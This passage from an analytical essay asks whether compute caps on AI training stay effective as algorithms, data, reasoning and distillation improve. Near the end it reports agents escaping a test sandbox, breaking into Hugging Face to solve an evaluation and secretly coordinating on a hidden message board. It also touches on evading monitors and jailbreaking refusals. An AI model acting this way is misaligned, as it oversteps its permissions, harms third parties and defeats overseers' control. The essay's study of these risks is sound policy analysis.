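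The scoring also doesn't seem to explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted sudden rises in scores on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of those tests with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. But Du and colleagues object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions.

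A model's Brier score, where lower is better, could improve smoothly because the model is learning to be less confident, and the ability to answer the questions could still appear suddenly afterwards. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that is always certain of the first option gets an average score of 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither uses the question. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain value, even when measured with continuous scores. If that is right, a developer could watch for such values, but would discover each one only after a model had passed it.

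*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists further tasks on which progress looked discontinuous under the alternative scores, including modular arithmetic. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during a single training run. The review's conclusion seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it means that better scoring would give developers earlier warning of some abilities but not others.

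### Abilities that depend on luck

Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, but two models that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities. The seed is a number that determines the parameters' random starting values and, usually, the random order of the training data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well on the longer sums and the others badly. As the models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump. The results still fell into two groups when the researchers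 used a continuous measure of error.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values and trained them further. They did this 80 times at each size, with multiple-choice questions making up a tenth of the data. Some of the models with half a billion parameters scored close to zero, and the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better. This is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities than the addition result, because the split came mainly from whether a model had learned to answer in the right format.

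If dangerous abilities behave like this, the probability of getting a dangerous model would rise with scale, and D would not be a single level. A harmless result at one size would then be weaker evidence that the next model is safe, even if the next model were no bigger. Suppose one in ten training runs at a certain size produces a dangerous ability. A developer who trains five models of that size has a 41% chance of producing at least one dangerous model. This is a problem for a developer who scales up until a task is solved, because trying again at the same size after a failure was supposed to be the cautious choice. Smaller increases in scale have a similar drawback, because they require more training runs, each of which could produce a dangerous model.

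Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all twenty models of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the runs they examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

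Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to some of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words it draws on. They copied the patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, and this restored most of the missing ability. So for these simple tasks, the jump reflected an abrupt change inside the model. A developer who tests only finished models could miss such a change for most of a training run, which supports Anthropic's original policy of testing during training too.

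Knowing the cause might let us predict the timing. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny networks that were identical except for their seeds. Each learned to attend to the previous word before it could copy repeated sequences. The time when this simpler mechanism formed predicted when copying would appear, typically 15% of the training run in advance. The loss gave almost no warning. But in a different artificial language, the mechanism also formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy, so it gave a false alarm every time. Combining it with early signs of copying in the network's behaviour removed the false alarms.

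Other researchers should repeat this result before anyone relies on it. Howe is the only listed author, and the networks had only one or two layers. The method also requires knowing in advance which mechanism comes first, and nobody knows which mechanism comes before the ability to plan a cyberattack.

### How far ahead developers can predict

Developers want to predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller models, but researchers disagree about how well this works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On each of the others, scores either got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On one test of common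 sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on existing data from only two projects, and they accept that better methods might make predictions more reliable.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a simple curve relating compute directly to accuracy on each of twelve tests. From the smaller runs, they predicted the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics.

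The two results may differ partly because Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy. That rule would exclude the model that completes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. Their work is good evidence that an ability that is already visible can be predicted across a fourfold increase. It does not help predict an ability that smaller models show no sign of, which is how a new dangerous ability would start out.

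Averages are also easier to predict than individual results. OpenAI used models with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its average performance on a set of programming problems, but found that results on single problems could get worse before they got better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that uses the loss on one set of text to predict the loss on another, for up to about twenty times the compute. A developer could use this to predict the loss on text about a particular subject, such as virology, but would still have to work out what a model with a given loss on virology papers can do.

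A forecast of what most models can do may also miss the unusual ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the best 2% would exceed at each amount of training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's agreement, this score was 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. When they fitted their estimates to older models and checked them against newer ones, the share of models above the estimated score was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2% on four of the six tests. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the forecast. Even a 2-point error could mean that twice as many models exceeded the estimated score as expected, and a safety margin has to allow for those models.

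### The record of frontier models

The most capable models have improved steadily by one measure and very suddenly by another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year.

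ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI into unfamiliar environments that people can solve. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra, run with the standard software that allows a fair comparison between models, reached 62.7% in early September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its usual pace, the Epoch index would have risen by only about seven points over those months.

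The two records are compatible. A combined index tends to rise smoothly because models' scores jump on different tests at different times. Even the ARC-AGI-3 scores look steadier when expressed as odds of success, which went from about 1 to 200 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods. But three scores are weak evidence of a trend, and in March there was only one, so nobody could have used this pattern to predict the rise before it began.

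No recent model has been far ahead of the index's trend in overall ability, which gives some support to scaling up in moderate steps. But the ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason not to use overall ability as a safety margin. With a gain of just seven points on the index, models went from almost complete failure to success on most of the test, and the same could happen with an ability that matters for safety. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A safety margin therefore has to allow for better elicitation of the current model as well as the greater ability of the next one.

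Neither record can show how large an increase in compute would be safe, because the models came from different companies, which improved their methods as well as their hardware, and developers may have paid special attention to puzzles like these once the test existed. The scores are more useful for deciding how often to test. If the odds of success triple every month, the success rate can rise from 5% for one model to 50% for its successor in less than three months, the shortest interval between Anthropic's regular risk reports.

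## Whether a fixed cap keeps holding as methods improve

As methods improve, developers can also train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. If governments had capped training in 2020 at the amount of compute used for GPT-3, they would still have allowed gpt-oss-20b.

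Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years.

### How fast methods improve

The estimate that most people quote comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on one or more of three standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data becomes more valuable over time:

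effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, t is the time in years, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at a rate of g + h. For example, if better methods doubled the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

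Ho and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. In the same analysis, they estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 46.

Over nine years, these rates multiply to a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues never saw a gain that large between any two models in their data, and they doubt that a tiny model could match a huge one even with every modern method. Their estimate covers only pretraining.

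In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index on 1,324 scores from 179 models, with a different scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, they used the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

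where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models from the same family, which share their methods and data but differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

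This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply a factor of 4 or 5, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

The rise in b is more useful for judging a cap than the factor of 6, because it is the improvement developers would still get if training compute stopped growing. It is about 0.3 a year, more than half of the 0.55 a year by which the leading models improved. At that rate, models would be 1.5 points better after five years under a fixed cap, which is almost one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This estimate is also very uncertain, and the yearly gain could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5.

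MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. For each level of a combined test score, it finds the least compute any developer had used to reach that level by each date, and fits a line through the results. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year on average across the levels, with more weight given to levels with better data. The median factor was 16.

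Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on tests. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute by a factor of about 40 a year.

But the rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high average. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and he withdrew that objection. His other doubts, which are harder to answer, are that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and that newer models often reason at length before answering, which uses compute that a training total leaves out. MIRI's overall guess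 is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output. Suppose the best model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times MIRI's proposed cap. If the compute needed to match it fell 16-fold a year, developers could do so under the cap in about 20 months. If it fell 3-fold a year, they would need a little over four years. After that they would have no better model to copy, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how far they could go beyond it.

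Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates, and its best guess is 10 times a year, including improvements made after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. It warns that the data are poor and that some of the estimates wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at the same time. The table shows what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be worth after five years at four of these rates. The last two columns show how far governments would have to lower the cap to keep it equally strict, and how long a single H100 would take to reach the lower cap at the speed Meta got.

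| Improvement per year | Value of 10^24 FLOP after five years, in today's terms | Equally strict cap after five years | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4 months |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4 days |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 7 hours |
| 16 times | 1.0 × 10^30 | 9.5 × 10^17 | 40 minutes |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a model trained at the cap five years from now would be as good as one trained today with six times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 6 times a year, MIRI's cap would by then allow more capable models than Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP allows today. The bottom rows are hard to believe, because they imply that one chip could do in hours or minutes what now takes thousands of chips. A rate measured over two years of unusually fast progress probably won't continue for five years.

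### Whether the gains depend on scale

These rates come from years when developers were also using much more compute every year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement resulted from that growth. They trained small models with and without various inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute, and all of them together, including the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

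The transformer was different, because its advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. This is what we would expect if the loss of the two designs falls at different rates. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove, suppose the old design's loss is A / C^a and the new one's is B / C^b, with b larger than a. The saving from switching designs is then proportional to

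C^(b/a − 1)

If b were 1.3 times a, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute would double the saving.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the amounts of compute typical of 2023 and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or about 2.1 a year. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and a better balance between parameters and data for another 3.7, and both matter more in large models. For developers who used only 10^16 FLOP, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20 over a decade, less than they gained from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that such limits would make good methods harder to find, since a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a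 small trial.

If they are right, the table understates how well a fixed cap would hold. A rate of three times a year includes the growth in the transformer's advantage as developers trained larger models, and a cap would stop that growth. Even at 2.1 times a year, which still includes some of the same growth, 10^24 FLOP after five years would achieve only what about 4 × 10^25 FLOP achieved at the start, roughly the amount Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

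However, this result supports a very low cap better than it supports one at 10^24 FLOP. Developers training at 10^24 FLOP already get a large advantage from the transformer. If somebody invented a design a hundred times more efficient at that scale, developers could use it at once to achieve what previously took a hundred times the compute. The cap would rule out only methods that need more than 10^24 FLOP to be worth using, and those methods can't weaken it.

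The extrapolation is also open to doubt. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they had to extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude. They admit that they may not have found the best settings for the LSTM, and a better-tuned LSTM could reduce the gap. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which may matter more than improvements in design.

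Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge expects Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used small training runs to compare improvements in model design with improvements in data. They changed the model from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the data from a 2019 collection of web pages to a carefully filtered modern one. Most of the gain came from the data.

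That weakens a cap on training, because collecting and cleaning text takes little or none of the compute that the cap limits. It might also explain why, as Epoch notes, models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. That improvement would be surprising if nearly all progress depended on scale.

Even if a cap slows the improvement of methods, the effect may come late. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years after the growth in compute does.

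### What researchers could have invented under a cap

A cap could still slow progress if researchers needed large computers to invent new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks this by listing 36 inventions that developers used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates from the original paper how much compute the researchers used and how fast their hardware was.

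A limit of 8 H100s would have allowed researchers to make about half of the 36 inventions, and so would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, and one H100 could now repeat them all in little more than a day. Nine of the inventions needed almost no compute in total, because they were faster ways to do the same calculations and the researchers only had to check that they worked.

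Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, so he had no obvious motive to make caps look weak. The agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, but 8 were enough for half of these inventions.

His method understates the compute that inventions need in some ways and overstates it in others. Published papers rarely describe failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones, and somebody usually has to test an invention again at larger scale before a company will rely on it. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to be frugal, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments or look for methods that suit small machines. He also doesn't measure how useful each invention was. If the half that needed large computers were the important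 half, a cap would slow progress more than his figures suggest. But the transformer, by far the most valuable invention in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, was one of those that needed little compute.

A cap may become more effective in future. Excluding inventions that needed almost no compute, the compute researchers used for each invention grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical invention of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP across all its experiments. But researchers may have used more compute just because they had more of it.

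### Gains that a training total leaves out

A developer can also improve a finished model, without much more training, by letting it reason for longer. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a combined index of tests when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that reasoning improved early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times the training compute would have.

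A cap on training barely touches this. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning take

2 × 3 × 10^9 × 20,000 = 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP

The model could do this eight billion times before it used as much compute as MIRI's cap allows for a single training run.

Training a model to reason takes compute, but it can improve the model more than spending the same compute on a larger pretraining run. In a separate 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. GPT-5 is nevertheless more capable, scoring 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by teaching a smaller model to reason than by making the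 model bigger, and had not had time to teach reasoning to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected later models to need more compute again.

Reasoning is one of many improvements that developers make after pretraining. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that a single such technique usually improved a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, a slightly wider range than Heim and Koessler's. Newer figures are scarce because companies rarely publish what they spend on this stage. Epoch AI found only one estimate of how much these techniques improve each year, an informal factor of 3 from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. If that is right and pretraining methods also improve threefold each year, the combined factor is 9, close to Epoch's overall guess of 10.

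Distillation gets around a training cap more directly. A developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the answers or probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, produces. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The usual count includes only the student's own training, so a developer could use a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to make a student that counts as 10^23 FLOP.

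Aguirre's cap would prevent this, because it applies to all the computation behind a model's output. The teacher's training counts, so the student in this example would have a total slightly above 2 × 10^26. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which model was the teacher. People can download many strong models and run them privately, and a student's parameters don't record which models taught it. AI also writes a growing share of the text on the web. If a model's total included the compute of every model whose text it learned from, nearly all new language models, including harmless ones, would have enormous totals.

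Distillation lets a student model approach its teacher's level with little compute, but imitation alone usually can't take it far beyond that level. If governments stopped all training above the cap, students would eventually catch up with the best existing teachers, and further progress would have to come from something other than distillation. So distillation is a bigger problem for a cap that exempts some developers, because those developers would keep producing better teachers.

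### DeepSeek and the slowed chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia's H800 chips, under something close to a hardware cap. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers after the United States restricted sales to China, in October 2022, of advanced chips that could exchange data quickly with one another. The H800 does the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as Nvidia's H100, but its links to neighbouring chips run at less than half the speed. Slower links can slow training because developers divide a large model among many chips, and each chip often has to wait for results from the others.

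DeepSeek's technical report describes how its engineers reduced the waiting on 2,048 of these chips. They arranged the work so that each chip could calculate while data was on its way, and reserved part of each chip for managing the traffic. They let the data for any one token travel to at most four machines. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and to send than 16-bit ones. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

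6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours, with each H800 averaging about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 85% of what Meta got from each H100, though some of DeepSeek's speed came from using 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, with less than a tenth as much training compute.

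DeepSeek's case is an imperfect natural experiment for a compute cap. The American rules slowed the links between chips, but DeepSeek could still choose how many chips to buy and how long to run them. A cap on total compute would have left it fewer options. DeepSeek may have wanted these efficiencies anyway, since they save money on any chip. Much of V3's advantage over Llama came from its design and data, which had little to do with the slow links.

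Still, the case shows how quickly good engineers can make up for a limit on one hardware feature. The United States banned sales of the H800 a year after the first rules, but by then DeepSeek already had access to H800s in China. Barnett thinks such export controls are unlikely to slow how fast rival countries improve their algorithms, because the hardware they already have is probably enough for the research.

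### Tightening the cap, restricting research or limiting use

The simplest response is to lower the cap every year, which the technical body in MIRI's agreement could do. To keep the cap equally strict, the body would have to know how fast methods were improving. If methods improved 6-fold a year and it lowered the cap only 3-fold, the cap would be 32 times looser in effect after five years. With those rates reversed, the cap would be 32 times stricter than intended, and people would go without systems no more dangerous than the ones they already had.

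A falling cap also gets harder to enforce. An RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, can do at most about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A cap that started at 10^24 would fall to that level in about five and a half years if it shrank threefold each year, or in a little over three years if it shrank sixfold. Inspectors would then have to watch every gaming PC. Faster gaming cards would make this happen sooner.

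Governments could instead try to stop methods from improving, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Barnett's figures support their reasoning, since inspectors who only count chips and operations would miss much of the progress. But if most of that progress comes from better data, restrictions on algorithms would leave its main source alone. To cover data too, the agreement would have to restrict choosing, cleaning and writing text, which publishers and search companies do as part of their ordinary business. A ban on research would also do nothing about published methods that nobody has combined yet.

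To limit reasoning, governments would have to cap inference too. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is far too high to stop a single model from reasoning for a long time, so they would need a much lower one, perhaps on the compute a model may spend on each task. Users could get around a per-task limit by dividing the work into smaller tasks and passing notes from one to the next.

The limit might also have to be very low. MIRI's analysis mentions a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 per success. At $2 an hour for an H100, $24 buys twelve hours on one chip. A limit strict enough to prevent such attacks would also stop a laboratory from letting a model spend a day designing one antibiotic, since an inspector who only counts operations can't tell the two jobs apart.

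## Whether a system can be useful and still below the dangerous level

A safe cap can leave people with a useful system only if the level a task requires, T, is below the dangerous level, D. If it isn't, even knowing D exactly wouldn't help. T may not be below D for some useful tasks, since designing an antibiotic and attacking a network may take similar amounts of computation and draw on many of the same abilities.

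In software security, a system capable enough to be useful might also be capable enough to be dangerous. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and an attacker has to find the same flaw before exploiting it, so a model that can help the defender can also do much of the attacker's work. It is less clear whether the same is true of other valuable jobs, especially original science.

### Why science may need dangerous thinking

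In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring any goals in the outside world, and Yudkowsky found this plausible. Such an AI might memorise a great many shallow patterns from other proofs and search through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

He thought science was harder to make safe. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI doing science also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it needs a model of that world. It usually has to design experiments too, which means searching for a set-up whose consequences will show which hypothesis is right. Planning an attack involves a similar search, for actions that will have the consequences the attacker wants.

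Yudkowsky compared this to driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Its makers could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

Ngo replied that people have evolved to seek power but hardly at all to do science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He added that an AI could analyse data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be less dangerous than doing experiments, but he couldn't see how it would save the world. This objection matters if, as Yudkowsky believes, the first AGI has to stop all later ones from causing a disaster, but it matters much less if a laboratory only wants an antibiotic.

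*Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on MIRI's website, applies the argument to useful science more generally. It argues that original science is hard because it takes a lot of work towards a particular outcome and involves many new kinds of obstacle. The worry is that a system good at getting around such obstacles would also be good at getting around the people trying to limit it.

Ngo also imagined an AI that could do experiments for hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nobody had trained it to remember things for that long. Yudkowsky had already thought of a similar precaution, which was to limit how much the system can attend to, raise the limit slowly, and stop at the level the task needs. But he didn't think such precautions would be enough to make the system safe, because information about earlier events can leak past the limit. He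 also recalled a network trained on about 380 tokens at a time that could then handle about 4,000.

An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests another way around such a limit. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment. To find the solution to an evaluation problem, they exploited a flaw to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had also set up a message board without the staff's knowledge and used it to work together. Agents can use a message board as shared memory, which a limit on each agent's attention doesn't cover.

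This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI can use its problem-solving ability in ways its makers never intended. But the break-in was not a catastrophe, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful product, so the incident doesn't show that T is above D.

Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easy they are to separate. Ngo answered that ignorance can also lead people to lump together abilities that are separate. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything able to see could also hear. So intuition is unreliable here, and researchers have to find out by trying to separate the abilities.

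### Choosing the least dangerous task

If some useful thinking is dangerous, a developer can at least follow Yudkowsky's minimality principle and choose the task that needs the least of that thinking. Ranking plans by how much of it they require from the AI can give a different order from ranking them by how risky the actions look.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would rather use an AI to engineer microscopic machines than to work out how to make AI safe. He thought the safety work would require the AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in great detail, even though the result could be a harmless-sounding research paper. Those abilities could also help the AI improve itself or manipulate its makers.

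Yudkowsky applies the same principle inside the AI. Most of its routine operations would look for strategies within a single subject. Searches across every subject would be rare and visible to the programmers, and would need their permission. A hardware cap can't enforce this, because a broad search may not take more computation than a long search within one subject.

The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure how dangerous a kind of thinking is, so people who disagree about which abilities are dangerous will rank the tasks differently. The principle also doesn't guarantee that even the least dangerous task worth doing has a T below D.

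### Tools that stop short of AGI

Every useful AI system so far has done its job without causing a catastrophe. Barring a treacherous turn, T is therefore below D for all the jobs that AI already does. Aguirre thinks people could get most of what they want from AI with systems below D. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of about GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth", even if nobody trained a larger one.

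Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends building tools that lack at least one of them. A program that bids in auctions can act on its own, but it is neither general nor very intelligent. AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, can do little else. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful but riskier, and he would require much more care with them.

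He also suggests combining several limited systems with ordinary software, so that people can follow what each part does. A single large network might be easier to build, but a cap on computation would make the modular design more attractive. This is a good argument for a cap even if the cap doesn't guarantee safety.

Aguirre admits that intelligence, generality and autonomy are hard to separate. Pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others, and a highly intelligent, general system may be easy to make autonomous, for example by running it in a loop and letting it use a computer. Neither step adds parameters, so a cap on size can't ensure that a tool won't be made autonomous.

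A narrow job can also need a broader system than it seems to. Driving is one task, but Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs a lot of general knowledge about the world to do it reliably enough. A narrow system can still be dangerous, and he would put an expert virology AI under stricter rules even if it only answered questions.

Aguirre's proposal is most convincing for tasks like predicting protein shapes, where the system makes one kind of prediction and scientists do the rest. It is less convincing for work that nobody yet knows how to divide this way. If the antibiotics laboratory needs a system that can decide for itself which experiments to run, that system would need some of the autonomy Aguirre wants to leave out.

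### Restricting what people can do with Astra

OpenAI restricted what most customers could do with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, instead of shrinking it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version reviews code for security problems and repairs flaws, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to show that a flaw can be exploited. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got full access to the model's hacking abilities.

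An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows how much such restrictions can change without a change in size. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol by training it to refuse fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the Cyber model answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, while Sol answered 1.5%. These figures don't measure how good the answers were.

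A hardware cap could not have produced this difference. A cap low enough to stop Astra from finding serious flaws for attackers would also have stopped it from finding them for defenders and made it worse at unrelated work. Restricting use lets customers keep most of the benefits. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse.

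But Astra still has the abilities it refuses to use. Someone who stole its parameters could train it to stop refusing, and users may find prompts that get around its refusals. Refusals also do little to stop a model that acts harmfully unprompted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* therefore describes monitoring that can stop actions the model may not have permission to take. However, Campus Technology reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, although the model is better aligned overall.

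So restrictions on use can raise the level at which a model becomes dangerous in customers' hands, but they do much less to raise the level at which it becomes dangerous on its own, which was Bostrom's main concern.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

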